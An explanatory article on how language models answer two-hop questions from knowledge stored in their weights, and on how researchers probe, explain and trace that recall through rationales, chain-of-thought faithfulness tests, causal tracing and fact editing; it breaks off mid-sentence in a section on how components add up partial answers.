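# Explaining multi-hop answers that language models draw from knowledge in their parameters

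## What does it mean for a model to answer from its parameters?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called parameters or weights, and in the process stores a great deal of factual information in them. Given "The capital of Hungary is", a capable model continues with "Budapest", although the prompt never names the city. Parametric knowledge is information that a model can use because training stored it in the weights, not because the current input states it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) calls this parametric memory. Some questions need two such facts, where the result of the first is the starting point for the second. When a model combines them without writing out any intermediate steps, researchers call this latent multi-hop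 reasoning.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an interpretability study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top prediction for the next word is "8". The prompt states neither that spiders spin webs nor that they have eight legs, so the model has to supply both facts. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

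### From prompt to prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. At first, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it.

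A layer does this in two ways. Its attention part moves information between positions: for each position it computes how relevant each earlier position is and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of what it finds there. In this way something about "spins webs" can reach the final word "is", where the model makes its prediction. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. (Which of these components hold facts is a question for the section on storage and recall.)

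After the last layer, a fixed unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector h at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from tokens to probabilities. To produce longer text, the model appends the chosen token to the input and computes the next prediction.

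Once training has ended, a model's weights are the same for every prompt. Its activations, the vectors it computes while processing a prompt, exist only for that prompt. The weights must somehow contain the fact that spiders have eight legs. If the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the intermediate answer "spider" would be an activation, present for only part of one forward pass. If the very next token has to be "8", the model must both identify the spider and recall its number of legs within the fixed number of layers in that pass.

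### Facts, hops and bridge entities

For facts of this kind, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use a notation that much of the later work shares. A fact is a triple (e, r, e′) of subject, relation and object, for instance (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). They keep to triples whose object is the only one or much the best known, so that the relation behaves like a function: r(e) = e′. Two facts form a chain when the object of one is the subject of the other. From (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula) comes

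r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃,

with the song as e₁ and Lula as e₃. Each application of a relation is a hop. Stevie Wonder, e₂, is the bridge entity, and the two-hop prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" refers to him only by description. The one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" has the same correct completion but requires one fact instead of two. The spider prompt fits the scheme a little loosely, since spinning webs is a habit and not a named entity, but its bridge entity is clear enough.

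Chains can be longer, and a question with k hops has k − 1 bridge entities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set this out for questions of up to four hops in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They also note that this notation describes the question and leaves open whether the network resolves the hops one by one or has stored the composed relation as a single association. A model that had often met "webs" near "eight legs" in its training text might get the number right without identifying the spider as an intermediate step.

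### What the passage supplies and what the weights supply

The Superstition question can also follow a statement in the prompt that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that his mother is Lula. Yang and colleagues note that models can then infer "Lula", and every fact the answer depends on is in the prompt.

Removing one of the two sentences creates a mixed case, in which the model needs both the passage and its weights to answer. If the passage still names the singer, it provides the bridge entity, and only his mother's name has to come from the weights. If the passage instead states that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula, it contains the answer, but the link between the song and Stevie Wonder has to come from the weights. Someone who checked only whether the answer string appears in the passage would mistake this second case for one where the model needs only the passage.

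With both sentences gone, the prompt is the bare question. Both facts now have to come from the weights.

The literature calls knowledge implicit when the input does not state it, and reasoning implicit when the output does not state it. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer, makes the reasoning explicit but not the knowledge. For example, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model may write that the animal is a spider, that spiders have eight legs, and that the answer is therefore eight. The written steps become part of the input for later tokens, but both facts still came from the model's parameters, because no document in the prompt supports them.

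### When does a model know a fact?

Any claim that a model combined two stored facts assumes that the model had stored both. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first widely used test for stored facts. Under its definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the gap in a sentence expressing it, such as "Dante was born in ___". The paper's benchmark, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), turned facts from Wikidata and other collections into sentences with gaps, mostly using one handwritten template per relation. It then ranked about 21,000 candidate words for each gap by the probability the model gave them.

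The strongest model at the time, BERT-large, ranked the right word first in 32.3% of cases on the main set of Wikidata facts. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to state them, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%. A baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common object for the relation scored 22.0%. On relations where subjects and objects both have many partners, BERT-large barely beat the baseline, at 24.3% against 22.0%. The gap was decisive only for one-to-one relations such as "capital of", at 74.5% against 1.8%. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned only which words occur together. The test can also underestimate what a model knows, because a model that fails on one template may succeed on another wording, so they regarded their scores as a lower bound.

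Later work confirmed both worries. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations to LAMA prompts, and that some of its correct answers were guesses from shallow lexical cues. One remedy is to compare whole statements, such as that Balach Marri died in Afghanistan or that he died in Iran. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes the BEAR probe, which adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a true statement and in alternatives with plausible wrong objects, then checks whether the true statement has the highest total.

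The other early line of work used ordinary questions. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) called this task closed-book question answering because, as in a closed-book exam, the model receives only the question and cannot search a document collection. They fine-tuned Google's T5 models on question sets without the accompanying documents. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion, and further pre-training on sentences with masked names and dates raised the largest model's accuracy to 60.5%. Scoring was a problem here too. Roberts and colleagues inspected 150 answers to another question set that automatic scoring had marked wrong. They found that 20 differed from the key only in phrasing, another 20 belonged to questions whose key was missing correct answers, and 17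 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without more context.

A single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether a model knows a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) therefore separates two conditions. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting that resembles the training text, such as the original Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers each of four questions most of the time, two in each direction (for example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). Of 2,150 facts, the strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 26–34% directly.

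Chain-of-thought steps, or the "thinking" that newer models produce before they answer, closed much of this gap. In models with built-in thinking, this text recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Since each question involved a single fact and there was nothing to chain, Calderon and colleagues conclude that the extra text mainly helps a model reach a fact it already stores. This complicates any comparison of two-hop answers with and without written steps, because an improvement may come from better recall of the single facts rather than from better combination of them.

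Some stored facts hardly ever surface at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define the degree of knowledge for a question q as the share of pairs, each made of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer ã, in which a scoring method S ranks the correct one higher:

K_q = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of all pairs)

The full definition averages this over all paraphrases of the question. S can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, using its activations. The internal score comes from a linear classifier trained on the model's activations as it processes a question together with a candidate answer. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking by output probability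 got only 3 of 8 pairs right, while the classifier got all 8 right.

The internal score was higher than the best external one for all three models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The experiment used only one phrasing per question to save compute, so it tests only part of the definition. The classifier is also shown the answer it judges, which is closer to recognition than to recall. This difference matters for two-hop questions, where the model has to retrieve the bridge entity without being shown it.

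How strictly a study defines "knows" also determines which two-hop failures count as failures to combine facts. Liu and colleagues, for example, sort wrong multi-hop answers by whether the model answered all the single-hop questions correctly. The older model GPT-J got at least one single-hop question wrong in about two thirds of these cases, and Llama 3 8B did in fewer than half.

### When the passage contradicts the weights

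Another kind of test uses prompts that contradict what the model has stored. If a model is told that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital, the answer "Warsaw" can only have come from its weights. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran this test on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets for five other relations. On average, the models gave the stored answer for 30% of the capitals, 58% of the official languages and 7% of the company founders.

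The last figure may partly reflect missing knowledge rather than deference to the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues also measured recall without the false statement, and for some relations the smaller models recalled nothing. GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, for example, could not name a single book author. Models with 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages, so for those relations the stored answer does compete with the passage. Larger models gave the stored answer more often, but the wording of the prompt could matter more than size. In Qwen3-14B, changing the prompt from a question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80).

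Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect when they rephrased their questions. The two results are compatible because Calderon and colleagues put no false statement in the prompt. In the conflict test, the wording affects whether the model answers from the prompt or from its weights, and a model that repeats "London" may still have "Warsaw" stored.

A passage can interfere with a model's stored answer even without contradicting it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a model that correctly names the director of *The Dark Knight* and then receives the same question after an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. The paper cites measurements on six models in which the stored answer was lost in over 60% of such cases. Conversely, an answer stated in the passage can still depend partly on the model's weights. *Task Matters* (2025) instructed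 models to ignore their own beliefs and rely solely on the passage, but every model still did best when the passage agreed with what it had stored.

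## Why are these answers harder to explain than answers found in the input?

When a passage contains the answer, an explanation can point to it. Researchers call this kind of explanation an extractive rationale: a selected part of the input that supports the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting words or sentences, and proposed two deletion tests for the rationales that models or explanation methods select. Let x be the input, r the selected part, x \ r the input without that part, and m the probability that the model gives to the answer it originally chose. Then

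sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

A good rationale has a sufficiency score near zero, because the model's confidence is about the same with only the selected words as with the full input. Its comprehensiveness score is high, because removing those words sharply lowers the model's confidence.

An invented passage reads: "Edda Lind designed the Carrow Point lighthouse, which opened in 1884. Lind grew up in Bergen and later moved to Hamburg. The lamp turns once every ten seconds." Asked in which city the lighthouse's designer grew up, a model answers "Bergen" with a probability of 0.95. The candidate rationale consists of "Edda Lind designed the Carrow Point lighthouse" and "Lind grew up in Bergen". If the model still answers "Bergen" with a probability of 0.93 when given only the question and these words, sufficiency is 0.02. If that probability is only 0.04 when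 the model is given the question and the rest of the passage, comprehensiveness is 0.91. The rationale passes both tests and contains the whole chain, including the bridge entity, Edda Lind.

DeYoung and colleagues intended both tests as measures of faithfulness. Much of the literature uses the definition in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led to the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and an explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree because every explanation simplifies. *Natural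 Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts the definition and the graded view.

An extractive rationale can also be unfaithful. Bergen is the only city in the lighthouse passage where anyone grows up, so a model could pick it without connecting Lind to the lighthouse. The two-part rationale would still pass both tests because it contains the word "Bergen". Only deleting the first sentence by itself would reveal the shortcut.

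DeYoung and colleagues found a related mismatch in real data. On MultiRC, whose questions draw on several sentences, they ranked words by the model's attention weights, by gradients and by LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of the input. Attention agreed best with the words people had marked (0.244 on a precision–recall measure, against 0.208 for LIME). But deleting attention's top words lowered the model's confidence by only 0.036 on average, compared with 0.029 for random words and 0.213 for LIME's top words.

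The deletion tests also have weaknesses. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, object that text with parts deleted is unlike normal input, so some of the drop may come from the damage rather than the lost evidence. There is also usually no known true explanation to compare the result with.

### The same tests on the spider question

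The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" comes without a passage. The obvious rationale would be "legs" together with "spins webs". A model given only these three words would probably still answer "8", and a model given the remainder, "The number of on the animal that is", could hardly do so. The rationale would therefore pass both tests, but it contains only the cue and not the facts that spiders spin webs and have eight legs.

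In the lighthouse example, one can delete the sentence about Bergen without changing the question. The spider prompt contains only the question, so any deletion changes what the model has to answer. Deleting "spins webs" removes the reason to think of a spider, but it also removes any other route from webs to the number eight. The word "spider" doesn't appear in the prompt, so it can't be deleted on its own.

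A reader who sees "spins webs" highlighted thinks of a spider at once and may assume that the model did too, so they may hardly notice the gap. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that an explanation can fail because the user misunderstands the model's process, not because the explanation is unconvincing.

Attribution methods give every input token a score instead of selecting some of them, and they run into the same limit. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with a blank and records the change in f, the model's raw score for the answer:

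φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with token i blanked)

Gradient methods compute how strongly a tiny change in a token's embedding, the vector with which it enters the model, would change f. One of them, integrated gradients, averages such gradients along a path from an all-blank prompt x′ to the real one. Apart from approximation error, its scores add up as follows:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

The same weights produce both terms on the right. The method divides the difference among the n prompt tokens and assigns none of it to the knowledge that turned "spins webs" into "8". That knowledge still affects the scores, because "webs" would presumably score lower in a model without knowledge of spiders. But a high score for "webs" is equally consistent with a model that retrieved "spider" and one that had only memorised a link between webs and eight.

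Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps of this kind also assume that the parts of the input contribute independently. They often do not. Without "spins", the words "animal that webs" still suggest a spider, so blanking one token at a time may give "spins" and "webs" low scores even though the pair is essential. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reviews methods that score pairs of tokens instead and arrange the results in a matrix. This solves the problem with "spins" and "webs", but the rows and columns of the matrix are still input tokens, and none of them stands for "spider".

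Sun, Atanasova and colleagues tried attribution on the more modest task of telling whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's weights. Like Fouilhé and colleagues, they used prompts that contradict stored knowledge, such as a passage that places the headquarters of the football club Newport County in Ankara. Across five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the five highest occlusion scores in the passage typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used. Integrated gradients and attention weights removed only about 9%, although both had scored well on conventional faithfulness tests. MechLight, which did best overall, finds the attention component that most favours the model's answer over its rival and highlights the tokens that component attends to. It removed about 16.5% in these single-passage conflicts. Even a perfect score on this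 task would establish only that the answer came from memory, without identifying the stored fact.

### No marked evidence, and more than one route

A person can mark the sentences in a passage that support an answer, but a model's weights aren't divided into units that can be marked this way. The training documents from which the model learned a fact do contain sentences, but tracing an answer back to them is a separate problem. *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) deals with an easier case, in which a list of candidate pieces of knowledge already exists. Even then, candidates may be redundant, incomplete or only partly relevant, so more than one set could count as the evidence. The paper's method, Knot, therefore estimates how much the model's prediction depends on each candidate instead of trying to recover one correct rationale. Redundancy also undermines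 comprehensiveness, because if a model stores the same fact in two forms, removing one may not change the prediction.

Different routes can also lead to the same answer, and the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. A model may answer "8" by directly associating webs with eight, or even by identifying the wrong animal, since scorpions and ticks also have eight legs. When the answer comes from a passage, an experimenter can block such routes by rewriting the passage. For example, adding a second person who grew up in Oslo to the lighthouse text would make "Bergen" harder to guess. What a model has learned about animals is harder to edit.

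Human annotation does not help much here because annotators cannot tell which facts the model used. They can write down which two facts the spider question requires, and they can mark the evidence in a passage with reasonable consistency. In the six ERASER datasets for which agreement between annotators was measured, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect. Human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

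They add that explanations have to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Suppose the model answers "6". It may have identified the spider but recalled the wrong number of legs, or it may have identified the animal as an insect and correctly recalled how many legs insects have. An annotator's note that spiders have eight legs wouldn't explain either error.

### Explanations in newly written sentences

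A free-text rationale explains an answer in newly written sentences, which may add facts that the input lacks. For the spider question, one such rationale is "Spiders spin webs, and a spider has eight legs," which states facts that a highlight of the input can't include.

In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) argued for natural language rationales using a picture of people at a restaurant table. One man is pointing at another person to tell the waitress who ordered the pancakes, because she is bringing food without knowing whose order is whose. Highlighted pixels can show the waitress, the plate and the pointing hand, but they cannot express this reason. The researchers built a system on the language model GPT-2 that wrote rationales for answers to visual questions. On a set of visual commonsense questions, people judged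 that 61% of the best version's rationales supported the answer, compared with 53% for a version that could not see the image and 87% for human-written rationales. The system received the correct answer in advance and only had to justify it, so these scores measure how plausible the rationales were and do not show how any model found an answer.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) examined whether free-text rationales could meet the standards developed for extractive ones. It used two datasets with human-written rationales, CoS-E and E-SNLI. CoS-E contains multiple-choice commonsense questions, with three options each in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11. E-SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one CoS-E example, the question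 is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

For each collection they fine-tuned several copies of T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters. One copy received the human rationale and the answer options, and another also received the question. If the rationales were sufficient, the second copy should have been no more accurate than the first. The table gives the accuracies as percentages. Its first column is calculated from the paper's scores for rationale quality, which are the accuracy with question and rationale minus the accuracy with the question alone.

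| Dataset | Question alone | Rationale alone | Question and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16 | 84.84 | 90.42 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75 | 68.63 | 80.84 |
| E-SNLI | 90.95 | 97.67 | 98.72 |

On CoS-E, adding the question to the rationale raised accuracy by 5.6 and 12.2 points, so the rationales were not sufficient on their own. On E-SNLI the gain was only about one point, probably because the annotators were instructed to write self-contained explanations. Low sufficiency is not a defect in a free-text rationale, because people write explanations to be read with the question.

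This result counts against the pipeline, a design that researchers had favoured for its faithfulness. In a pipeline, one model produces a rationale and a second model answers from the rationale alone, so the rationale is necessarily what the second model used, though how the first model arrived at it remains unexplained. On CoS-E v1.0, the second model's accuracy was 84.84% with human rationales but only 53.47% with the first model's. With rationales from a joint model, which produces the answer and the rationale together, it was 62.00%. But adding even these rationales to the question lowered accuracy by about 6 points on both versions of CoS-E, compared with the question alone.

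### Do the answer and the rationale belong together?

Joint models perform better than pipelines, but nothing in their design ties the rationale to the answer. A large enough network could learn to answer questions and write convincing explanations as separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore proposed two tests of whether the rationale and the answer are associated.

In the first test, robustness equivalence, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the input embeddings and recorded when each output failed. On CoS-E v1.0, answers and rationales both held up to a noise variance of 15 and failed at 20, where the rationale for the hamburger question became "a hamburger is a hamburger". If only one had failed, that would have been evidence against a connection between them. The joint failure is weaker evidence for a connection, since strong noise in a shared input could also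 disable two unconnected mechanisms.

The second test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the answer and the rationale depend on the same input tokens. Wiegreffe and colleagues computed gradients for each output separately, masked the 10, 20 or 30% of input tokens that scored highest for one output, retrained the model on the masked data and measured the effect on the other output. Masking the tokens that mattered for the answer damaged the rationale more than random masking did, and vice versa. All three datasets passed both tests.

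Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. On a two-hop question, for example, a model's answer "8" and its sentence about spiders may both depend on the tokens "spins webs", and both may fail under noise. This could happen even if the model reached "8" by a direct association and only brought in the spider when it wrote the explanation.

### What the human rationales contained

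The rationale-only copy did surprisingly well, beating the copy given only the question on both versions of CoS-E. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) offer a likely reason in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. They classified all 1,221 rationales in the development set of CoS-E v1.11 and found that 51.5% gave away the answer and 88.45% added no background knowledge. For example, the rationale for a question about where to find a cheap book was "discount shop retail shop", which names the correct option but explains nothing. Fewer than 5% added background knowledge without giving away the answer, as did the rationale for why a basketball with a hole is not full of air, which said that air cannot stay in an object with a hole in it.

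The share depends on who judges the rationales. In a smaller comparison of 120 questions, crowd workers found background knowledge in 30.0% of the CoS-E rationales, more than twice the share in the full count. They found it in 85.8% of the rationales from ECQA, a later collection that covers the same questions and explains why each option is right or wrong. On either count, most CoS-E rationales don't state the knowledge that the question leaves out, which is what free text was supposed to do for these questions. A model that learns to imitate them can score well with explanations that contain none of the facts it needed.

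Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, built a metric to catch such cases. They first construct a vacuous rationale b that merely joins question and answer, for example "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluation model g′ then predicts the answer y from b alone, and a second model g predicts it from b together with the real rationale r:

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

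The score is positive if r adds information that supports the answer, about zero if it adds nothing, and negative if it supports a different answer. On ECQA, REV gave vacuous rationales low scores, while two earlier metrics, which measured only how much a rationale improved prediction accuracy, gave them high scores. But g and g′ are separately trained T5 models, so REV measures only what the text of an explanation contributes. The model that wrote the explanation may have answered without using any of it.

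### Testing explanations against the model's knowledge

The T5 models in these studies had to learn from human examples how to explain. Current models write fluent explanations on request, and newer work focuses on whether those explanations match what the model did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. It cites earlier work in which some explanation methods produced the same output after researchers randomised the model's weights. A method that fails in this way cannot explain answers from stored knowledge, because randomising the weights destroys the knowledge that the explanation should describe.

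One way to test faithfulness metrics is to edit what a model knows, so that it is clear in advance which explanations are faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) gives two copies of a model different versions of the same fact, with Berlin in one and London in the other, and has each copy generate an explanation. The editing ensures that the first copy's explanation is faithful to the first copy and that the second copy's explanation is not, so a metric should score the first explanation higher for that copy. The test doesn't require people to guess what happened inside the model.

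Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, apply the deletion test to the model's weights instead of its input. They take a step from the model's written reasoning, such as "spiders have eight legs", train the model to forget the information in it and check whether the answer changes. The reasoning counts as faithful if the answer changes for at least one step. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) adds a graded version, the share of steps for which the answer changes.

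According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the unlearning test examines the answer a model gives without written reasoning, and applies only where that answer matches the one it gives with written reasoning. It therefore tests stored knowledge and not merely the written steps. With four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, Tutek and colleagues could often change the answer by unlearning a key step, but these steps did not align well with the ones people found plausible. The procedure constrains changes to the model's other behaviour, but unlearning may still damage more than the targeted fact. If the answer stays the same, the model may have had another way to reach it.

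*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's explanations with its activations on two-hop questions. In the question "What is the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*?", the bridge entity is Ingmar Bergman and the answer is Sweden. The model answers, then explains its answer. A second model extracts the bridge entity from the explanation, and a decoding method turns activations from the original forward pass into text. If the named bridge entity appears in that text, the explanation counts as faithful.

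Bhan and colleagues ran this on four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, which answered only 7 to 22% of the questions from one dataset correctly. They found the correct bridge entity in the activations for just 48 to 65% of the correct answers, but it appeared in 58 to 78% of the explanations for those answers. For the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 65% and 78%, so some of its explanations included the correct bridge entity even though the decoder had not found it in the activations. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached these answers through direct associations or in some other way. The decoder may also have missed bridge entities that were there, and finding one does not by itself prove that the model used it for the second hop.

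## How is a single fact stored and recalled?

Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model that knows the fact continues with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe the recall of such a fact in three steps:

1. The early MLP layers add information about Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the last token of the subject.
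2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the final position.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute, Apple, from the vector at "Music" and adds it at the final position.

Attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so the vector at "Music" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the owner, the founder or the country. The MLP layers at that position therefore load many attributes at once, and later layers have to select one.

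Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. To see what a subject's vector contained partway through the model, they applied the unembedding matrix to it as if the current layer were the last, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, an American football player, GPT-J's list at layer 22 included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero at the subject's position cut that share by about 88% in GPT-2, whereas doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

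They then blocked attention from the final position to chosen earlier positions, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%. This second effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final position before the attribute does.

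Attention consists of parallel units called heads, each with its own weights. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer extracted the predicted answer, meaning that the answer was the highest-scoring token in the layer's contribution to the final position. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent attribute. Some heads apparently store facts themselves, as MLPs do, rather than only transporting them. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights already linked the subject to the answer.

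### MLP layers as key-value memories

An earlier paper offers an account of how an MLP layer could hold attributes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer, leaving out constant terms, as

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector at one position, each row of the matrix K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The layer multiplies x by every key. The function f, such as ReLU, then replaces negative results with zero, and the resulting numbers determine how much of each value goes into the output.

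In an invented example, vectors have three coordinates that stand for "spider", "sea animal" and "eight legs". (Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, which rarely have such neat meanings.) At the token "spider", x is (2, −1, 0), and the layer has three memories:

| Memory | Key | x · key | After ReLU | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0, 0, 3) |
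| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (0, 0, 4). Adding them to the residual stream changes (2, −1, 0) to (2, −1, 4), which still encodes the spider and now also encodes eight legs. Two memories supplied the leg count, and neither was essential.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 text beginnings from the training data that activated each key most strongly. Experts found at least one recurring pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to texts about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word of its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with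 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched.

A typical input activated 10–50% of the memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it. So a fact does not necessarily have its own row, even in a layer that works like a memory.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way to find out which activations matter for recalling a fact. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", whose correct completion is "Seattle":

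1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, "The Space Needle". The model loses much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" usually drops.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but replace one activation, at one token and layer, with its value from the clean run. All later computations then continue from there.

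If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information that the model could use to produce the answer. Two differences measure this:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.400, or 43% of the probability lost to the noise. In practice, researchers often restore several adjacent layers together.

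Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 regained 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token regained at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When the researchers held the MLPs at this token in their corrupted state, restoring the vector in the lowest layers no longer helped. The early vectors evidently contribute to the answer through the MLPs that process them next.

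*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In both models, it again traced recall to early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token.

Tracing identifies activations, however, and a fact has to be in the weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to overwrite facts directly with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second weight matrix W of one MLP layer. The key k\* is the layer's internal activation at the end of the subject's name, averaged over short random texts that precede the name. An optimisation procedure finds a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME then chooses the new matrix Ŵ so that

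Ŵk\* = v\*

while changing the results for other keys as little as possible. On 10,000 facts from a standard test set, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. (Whether it also changes answers that depend on the edited fact is a separate question.)

### Adding up partial answers

In the three-step account, attention selects the right attribute from the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found less selection and more addition. They studied Pythia-2.8B, using the fact that the final vector is the sum of what all components have written to it. Apart from a rescaling, the score of a token t is therefore also a sum,

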